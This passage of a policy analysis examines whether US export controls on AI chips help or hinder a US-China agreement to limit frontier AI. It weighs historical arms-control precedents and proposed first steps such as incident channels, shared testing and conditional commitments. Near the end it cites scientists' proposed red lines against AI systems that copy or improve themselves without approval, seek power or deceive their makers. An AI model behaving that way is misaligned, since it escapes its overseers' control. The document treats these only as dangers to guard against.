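1. A shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back. The amount of computing power they rent abroad suggests that they need more than they can get at home. But the controls leak. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow sellers to export to China. If so, they may have obtained the chips illegally or rented them abroad.
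2. A larger lead gives American developers time to be careful. A laboratory whose nearest rival is nine months behind can spend three of those months on safety tests and stay in front. It could not do that if the rival were three weeks behind. Amodei's plan depends on this, because China would join only in its last step.
3. Americans would use that time for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training in 2026, which suggests that companies can afford short delays. But Trump has never offered to spend any of the lead on a slowdown.
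4. Beijing wants the chips enough to give something up for them. The H20 deal supports this in part, because Lutnick presented the chips as part of an exchange. But Washington received magnets for them, and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chips.

The second and fourth steps also conflict. If Washington trades away its controls, China gets more computing power, which shrinks the lead that was supposed to give the United States time to be cautious. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer made a similar objection in May, posting that access to the H200 "threatens our lead in the AI race".

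### The case that controls discredit safety proposals

Critics of the controls think they make a joint limit less likely, and their argument also has four steps:

1. Beijing believes the controls are meant to hold China back. Xi complained about them at Woodside and Lima, and his foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. American documents give it some grounds. In the H200 rule, the Commerce Department cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority".
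2. Chinese officials extend this suspicion to American proposals about AI safety. Sullivan's account of the Geneva talks, in which Beijing saw such proposals as "a trap", supports this. The Global Times attack on Amodei's essay is weaker evidence, because the essay also called for chip controls.
3. This suspicion is the main thing keeping Beijing from accepting limits. Here the evidence is thin. China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 in a plan published in 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls, so it had reasons of its own to keep going.
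4. Relaxing the controls would therefore make Beijing more willing to hold back. The H20 and H200 decisions produced no public Chinese offer on AI development. They are a poor test, however, because Washington kept its best chips out of reach and asked for nothing on AI in return.

### What would settle the argument

If export controls let American developers slow down without losing their lead, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen after the November rule takes hold, and American developers should spend some of the extra time on longer testing. If they simply trained faster, the main argument for the controls would look much weaker, however large the gap became. An offer from Beijing to admit inspectors in exchange for chips would show that the controls are also useful in negotiations.

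If the critics are right, China is likely to cancel AI meetings or refuse to discuss risks after Washington tightens the controls, and to become more forthcoming when Washington eases them. So far this has happened only in part. Xi agreed to AI talks at Woodside a month after the 2023 controls, and to the dialogue in Washington about two weeks after the distillation advisory. At Shenzhen, three days after the rule on overseas data centres, China called for cooperation on AI safety in its readout and did not mention chips.

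Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that this silence was unsurprising because Beijing was focusing on the overall direction of the relationship. The silence may also mean that the controls do not stop Beijing from agreeing to talks that require little of it. The controls had a more obvious effect on the Geneva talks. Neither government has blamed the chip rule for the apparent lack of a November round.

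Both arguments could be partly right, since controls can slow Chinese developers and also make their government more suspicious. A US administration that wanted a joint pause would probably have to offer some access to chips in return for limits and inspections. The inspectors would need to arrive before the chips, because having the chips first would make it easier for China to break the agreement.

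### A truce renewed two months at a time

The Busan truce was due to expire on November 10, 2026. Bessent announced in September that the two governments would extend it to January 10, and China put its side of the extension into effect on November 9, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). On November 24, three days before the separate suspension of the minerals ban was due to expire, Beijing extended the suspension to January 27, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported.

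Deadlines this close make a difficult new subject less attractive. If American officials demanded limits on AI and the talks went badly, American manufacturers could lose access to Chinese minerals within weeks, and China could face higher tariffs just as soon. The same negotiators also have to spend much of their time preserving existing agreements, where even the simpler promises need attention. Bessent said in September that China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

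Linking a pause to the truce would also make the pause less stable. Suppose, for illustration, that the governments renew the truce every two months and each renewal has a 90 percent chance of success. The truce would then have a 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, chance of surviving all six renewals in a year. If either side would abandon the pause when the truce failed, the pause would be no more likely to last the year, even if neither side violated it while it was in force.

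One advantage of frequent deadlines is that they give the presidents reasons to keep meeting. After talks with He in September, Bessent said they had discussed whether to do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". A bigger deal could help with AI, because a government could make a concession on frontier models in return for one on tariffs or minerals. But it would also give industries in both countries that disliked any part of the deal a reason to oppose all of it.

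Short extensions also slowly reduce the value of what Washington can offer. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) pointed out that companies that find new suppliers to escape a trade dispute often keep them after it eases. Research on the 2018–19 trade conflict found that American companies took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier, so they had little reason to give one up for a brief truce. Similarly, if Washington may cancel a chip licence within months, Chinese AI companies have good reason to keep investing in Huawei's chips even while they can buy Nvidia's. As Chinese chips improve, Beijing would give up less in an AI agreement to get American ones.

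## Whether small agreements have led to binding limits before

The AI dialogue, the planned incident channel and the unwritten understanding on military decisions leave both countries free to build whatever they want. Many supporters of such modest steps hope they will make limits possible later. Earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, hacking and trade offer some evidence on whether that tends to happen.

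Sullivan was optimistic in his interview with The Times, calling the Lima statement on nuclear decisions "a breaking of the seal". The two governments had shown they could agree on something about AI, so they could try for more. Before the Beijing summit, CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, suggested that Trump begin with the same promise and go much further. Regular meetings could build trust, because officials who have seen small promises kept have more reason to believe larger ones. The meetings could also produce the definitions and test methods that negotiators would need to write a limit.

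A small agreement can also replace a limit by letting leaders claim success and calming the public, which reduces the pressure to do anything harder. After Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen in November, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, said the world needed more than "diplomatic theater and photo opportunities", according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

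Others doubt that any approach would produce a worthwhile limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that Beijing would view a limit on its AI similarly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), another American think tank, claims almost the opposite, that Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because it plans to cheat while Americans obey the rules. That claim rests partly on an analogy with Soviet behaviour, but the Soviet record is more mixed than the analogy implies.

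Four conditions help explain why some agreements worked: rough parity between the two sides, a recent scare, cheap checking and support at home.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The nearest precedent for an AI pause is the halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years from 1953, and people around the world came to fear the radioactive fallout (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). In March 1958 Moscow announced that it would stop testing. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

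The day after the scientists finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the other two countries did the same. All three hurried through some last tests that autumn and then stopped. They had no treaty and no inspectors, yet none of them carried out a full-scale test for nearly three years. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

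Meanwhile the three governments tried to make the halt permanent. They got stuck on underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960 Moscow offered three inspections, compared with the 20 the Americans suggested, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. New American data, which later turned out to be wrong, made detection look harder than the Geneva scientists had thought and gave opponents of a ban another argument.

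The negotiators came close to a deal in the spring of 1960, when they agreed to ban all but small underground tests and left the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of a deal there. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, under pressure from his military, resumed testing in September 1961 during a crisis over Berlin. US President John Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. AI developers who kept buying chips during a pause could similarly speed up development when it ended.

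Khrushchev had a reason to refuse inspectors even if he meant to comply. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating often reveals enough to make the monitored country less safe. Chinese officials who worry that inspectors would help American export controls have a similar concern.

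### A hotline, then a treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. That December the United States proposed a direct line between the two leaders, and Moscow accepted in April 1963. Nautilus Institute's *NUCLEAR HOTLINES* calls the line the first exception to the Cold War stalemate in arms control. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on June 20 and joined Britain in signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5.

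The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, which makes this the best-known case of a communication channel followed by a binding limit. But the Cuban missile crisis seems to have produced both. The hotline also did nothing to resolve the dispute over inspections, which prevented agreement on a full ban in 1963, according to a declassified American history from the LBJ Library (2025). The negotiators avoided that dispute by banning only tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Western governments had suggested such a ban several times since 1959, and the talks took ten days once Khrushchev accepted the idea in July 1963.

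The five years of argument were useful because they had taught both sides what they could check. Supporters of modest steps can fairly cite the Geneva scientists' work as a success, but the hotline is weaker evidence for their view.

Kennedy also had to make concessions at home. He won over the military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) says that the treaty reduced fallout but also public pressure for a full ban, because the most visible and hated part of the arms race had ended. Governments did not complete a full ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. This is the clearest case of a small agreement replacing a larger one, although the treaty also became a precedent for later arms control.

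Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, which may have broken the treaty. According to the National Security Archive (2013), both governments avoided disputing these possible breaches in public. A limit on AI would need some of the same tolerance, since measurements of compute will never be exact.

Beijing had good reason to dislike the 1963 test ban treaty, its first experience of a limit set by great powers, because two stronger countries had aimed it at China. Kennedy wanted the treaty partly to isolate China before it could test a bomb, and his advisers considered joint military action with Moscow against the Chinese programme. China tested its first bomb anyway in October 1964.

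The hotline proved useful. American and Soviet leaders exchanged 20 messages on it during the Six-Day War of June 1967, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, found that Moscow used the line for far more than its designers had intended. They also judged it a poor way to negotiate in a crisis, especially when ordinary diplomats cannot keep up with its speed.

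### What satellites could count

By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and both countries had satellites that could photograph missile silos and submarine yards. That year President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, together known as SALT I. A treaty limited missile defences, and a second agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and at sea for five years. Each side checked the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. A permanent commission dealt with complaints.

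Both countries mostly kept to the launcher limits. But satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, so the negotiators did not limit warheads, and both countries put several on each missile. Their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the 1970s. A limit on AI training compute could have a similar result, because developers would put more effort into better training methods, which inspectors cannot count.

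Some of the smaller agreements of this period came out of the talks on limits. In September 1971, while SALT I was still under negotiation, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and to move the hotline onto satellites. Officials already negotiating a limit can reach smaller agreements along the way, so modest steps may not be a stage that comes before serious talks.

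### Inspectors, and a treaty without them

US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev went further in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors observed the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept watch outside one missile factory in each country for 13 years.

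Gorbachev accepted the inspections that Khrushchev had refused, and a smaller agreement had made this easier. In Stockholm in September 1986, 35 countries, including both superpowers, promised to announce large military exercises in advance and let foreign inspectors watch them. This gave the Soviet military some experience of inspectors before a treaty opened its missiles to inspection. The Stockholm agreement is therefore stronger evidence for modest steps than the 1963 hotline. Even so, Gorbachev probably accepted inspections mainly because he wanted to cut military spending and improve relations.

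A year after the treaty, Washington and Moscow were also running the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* distinguishes from the leaders' hotline. The centers' staff exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require, so they have routine work even when there is no crisis.

The INF Treaty eventually failed. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

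The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, shows that legal force alone does not ensure compliance. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

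Biopreparat is a worrying precedent for AI because a laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment and knowledge as one that makes weapons. Even when a treaty allows inspections, its members may not request them. Baker and colleagues point out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand inspections of suspicious sites, but that none had taken place when they wrote.

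### The 2015 pledge on cyber theft

In September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for its companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The two governments set up ministerial talks and a hotline for complaints, but the main check came from private security companies that investigated break-ins.

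One of them, FireEye, reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The pledge cannot explain all of this, because the fall began in mid-2014, before the pledge. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Some hackers may have become harder to detect. But FireEye saw the steepest drop around the summer of 2015, when American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.

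By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise. That December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking companies around the world on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose from new American penalties.

The cyber pledge probably helped for a year or two. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* claims that the Lima statement went further than any agreement the two governments had reached on another shared problem in fifteen years. The cyber pledge is a good reason to doubt this, because it called for Beijing to stop something it was doing.

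### Purchases that never came

The Phase One trade deal of January 2020 had exact purchase targets and better enforcement terms than any AI understanding. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at its 2017 level. If three levels of talks failed to resolve a complaint, the complaining government could impose a penalty such as a tariff. The other government could not retaliate if it thought the penalty was in good faith. If it thought the penalty was in bad faith, its only remedy was to leave the deal.

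Anyone could check China's purchases in public trade statistics. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, found that China bought about 58 percent of the total it had promised and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall. But neither Trump nor Biden used the deal's penalty clause to raise tariffs. Good statistics and written penalties did little to hold China to the deal because nobody wanted another round of the trade war.

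### Hotlines that nobody answers

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but China has often declined to use them. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

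Asia Times more gently describes the military hotline as "used sparingly" by officials. Chinese officers may lack the authority to speak before the party leadership has decided on a position. Some Chinese strategists also think that a reliable hotline would make American forces bolder near China's coast. A new AI hotline could have both problems, since neither is about equipment. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three nuclear powers at Shenzhen. His proposal would be more convincing if Chinese officials first answered calls on the existing hotlines.

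### China's refusal to limit its nuclear weapons

China has long said that it will not accept nuclear limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each. China's total may reach 1,000 by 2030, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026). Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that China had said before the Beijing summit in May that it would not discuss this growth.

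The meeting with Putin in November produced a promise of talks on nuclear risks but no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement left out the usual demand for American and Russian cuts. The omission probably doesn't mean much, because China still seems to make the demand in private. Trump told Fox News that same morning that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he would give up 2,000 warheads.

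China's refusal to accept nuclear limits is an imperfect guide to what it would do on AI, because it is much closer to the United States in AI models than in warheads. But China is further behind in chips than in models, and Beijing could use that gap to demand that the leader cut first, as it did with nuclear weapons.

### Which conditions mattered

| Agreement | Result | Rough parity | Recent scare | Cheap checking | Support at home |
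|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Unwritten halt that lasted nearly three years | No | Fallout | Not underground | Divided |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Binding; ended American and Soviet tests in the air | No | Cuba and fallout | Yes | Yes, at a price |
| SALT I, 1972 | Binding; launchers frozen while warheads grew | Yes | No | Yes, by satellite | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Binding; Moscow broke it in secret | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
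| INF, 1987 | Binding; 2,692 missiles destroyed, ended in 2019 | Roughly | Tension of the early 1980s | No, but both paid for inspectors | Yes |
| Cyber theft, 2015 | Political; fewer intrusions, then charges of breach | Partly | Major breaches and a sanctions threat | Partly | Yes in America, unclear in China |
| Phase One, 2020 | Signed deal; about 58 percent of purchases made | Partly | Tariff war | Yes | Yes in America, unclear in China |
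| Limits on Chinese warheads | Refused | No | No | Never negotiated | No sign in China |

Rivals have not always needed rough parity to agree on a binding limit. The United States had far more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union in 1963, but a ban on atmospheric tests did not reduce its lead and allowed the Soviets to keep testing underground. Parity matters much more when a limit would keep one side behind, and China would suspect a cap on frontier AI of doing that.

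Verification appears to matter most for whether a limit holds. The agreements that changed behaviour for longest were checked by satellites, seismographs or inspectors. The Phase One trade deal shows that checking is not enough if nobody will impose a penalty. A scare can prompt leaders to negotiate, but fear of fallout had existed for years before the 1963 test ban treaty and did not settle the dispute over inspections.

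These eight cases suggest that a small agreement helps when it gives negotiators something they will need for a binding limit, as the Geneva scientists and the Stockholm inspections did. It gets in the way when it removes the visible harm that made people demand a limit. Eight cases cannot prove this, and the list probably makes small agreements look more effective than they are, because these cases are famous and historians write less about agreements that led nowhere.

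### Where AI is different

Governments owned the bombs and missiles, so they could order an end to testing or have the weapons destroyed. Most frontier models belong to private companies, which have investors to satisfy and can move work abroad. China Focus attributes the limited success of American trade policy to companies that rerouted their business to avoid tariffs and export controls. Chinese companies have already done something similar by renting chips in Singapore.

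A ban on nuclear tests also took nothing away from ordinary people. People use AI to write software, study diseases and answer customers, so a halt that went beyond frontier training would have opponents across many industries. The Biological Weapons Convention avoided a milder version of this problem by banning hostile purposes instead of equipment, but this made compliance almost impossible to check.

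AI also changes faster than negotiators work. Five years passed between Eisenhower's offer and the 1963 treaty. If the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of five-year talks would take only about 4×10²³ by the end, and the negotiators' first draft would be useless. Satellite monitoring of silos, by contrast, remained useful for decades.

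Finally, a training run produces nothing like the fallout from nuclear tests, which crossed borders, alarmed voters and let other countries measure what had happened. A company can have a dangerous model on its servers without anyone outside knowing. The July attack on Hugging Face was visible, but it revealed a danger only after training had finished. Satellites can often find large data centres, as they can missile silos, but they cannot see what is inside.

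### The steps now on offer

Researchers mostly propose starting with goals the two governments already share. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would start with misuse by non-state actors, especially AI-enabled hacking and biological weapons. Cooperation on misuse requires neither parity nor inspectors, and the scares of 2026 have given both governments a motive. But it leaves out what each government fears most about the other. Froman (2026) complained in May, in *Beyond Taiwan, a ‘Decent Peace’ at the Trump-Xi Summit*, that such talks did not seem to include China's own use of AI in its military or in hacking.

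An agreed definition of an AI incident would be another small step. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements still don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The nuclear centres of 1987 are a better model than the leaders' hotline because their staff handle routine notices. If American and Chinese technicians exchanged a test message every day and a report on minor incidents every month, each government would soon notice when the other stopped answering. The step requires companies to report incidents at home, so it depends more on domestic support than on trust. VOA reported Sisson's view that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, which would require a separate, faster route.

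Shared testing could do the most to prepare for a limit. As *MAD problem* suggests, the two countries could agree on how to measure dangerous behaviour without telling each other their results. This would be a modern version of the 1958 Geneva conference. It would mostly need competent scientists, but the same article reports complaints that the necessary technical experts are missing from the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with specialists, and that the talks remain a modest exchange of good practice, with no arms-control deal in view. That would make the talks easier to start, but if officials refuse to discuss what should follow a failed test, the exchange could go on for years without bringing a limit closer.

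Chinese and Western scientists have already suggested what a test should look for. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed "red lines" for AI systems. Under these, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or consistently deceive its makers. At a later meeting in Venice, participants called for developers to show that their systems would not cross such lines. The scientists could not commit their governments, but they showed that experts from both countries can agree on a list of dangers.

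Red lines could become conditional commitments, in which each government promises to stop certain work if a named danger appears and the other stops too. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, called promises of this general kind "if-then commitments". Kennedy made a simple one in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. A conditional promise is easier to make than an immediate pause, but it needs a way to detect the danger that both sides trust. American companies would also probably reach the danger first. If each country had to stop only when its own models became dangerous, the United States would have to halt while Chinese developers caught up. A rule that stopped both at once would be fairer to the United States, but Beijing would suspect the Americans of choosing when to trigger it.

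Advance notice of very large training runs would follow the model of the Stockholm agreement, which required armies to announce exercises before there were limits on them. According to an analysis of a US-China deal along these lines in War on the Rocks, a defence website, each improvement in checking can expose more secrets, and the AI tools that help inspectors find violations also help them guess what else a site is doing. Advance notice therefore needs some of the privacy technology that researchers have not finished building. A rough notice, with a date range and a size band, could come sooner and would still teach both sides to count training runs the same way.

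A temporary limit would need reliable verification, confidence on both sides that stopping would not lose them a lead, and enough support in Washington to survive an election. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight sets of earlier agreements, including the 1972 missile defence treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none with specific criteria for when its limits should end altogether. He recommends a limit that lasts for a fixed period. After it ends, a new organisation set up at the start of the period would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely go ahead. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre.

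Finke would rather have a condition that measures the danger accurately than one that both sides can easily verify. The test ban talks suggest that easy verification matters more, since governments that could not agree on what caused a tremor are unlikely to agree on when AI has become safe. A fixed date is crude, but both governments can easily verify that it has passed. The one-year testing pause that Eisenhower offered lasted nearly three years, which was long enough for the three governments to make a deal on inspections if they had been able to agree on one.
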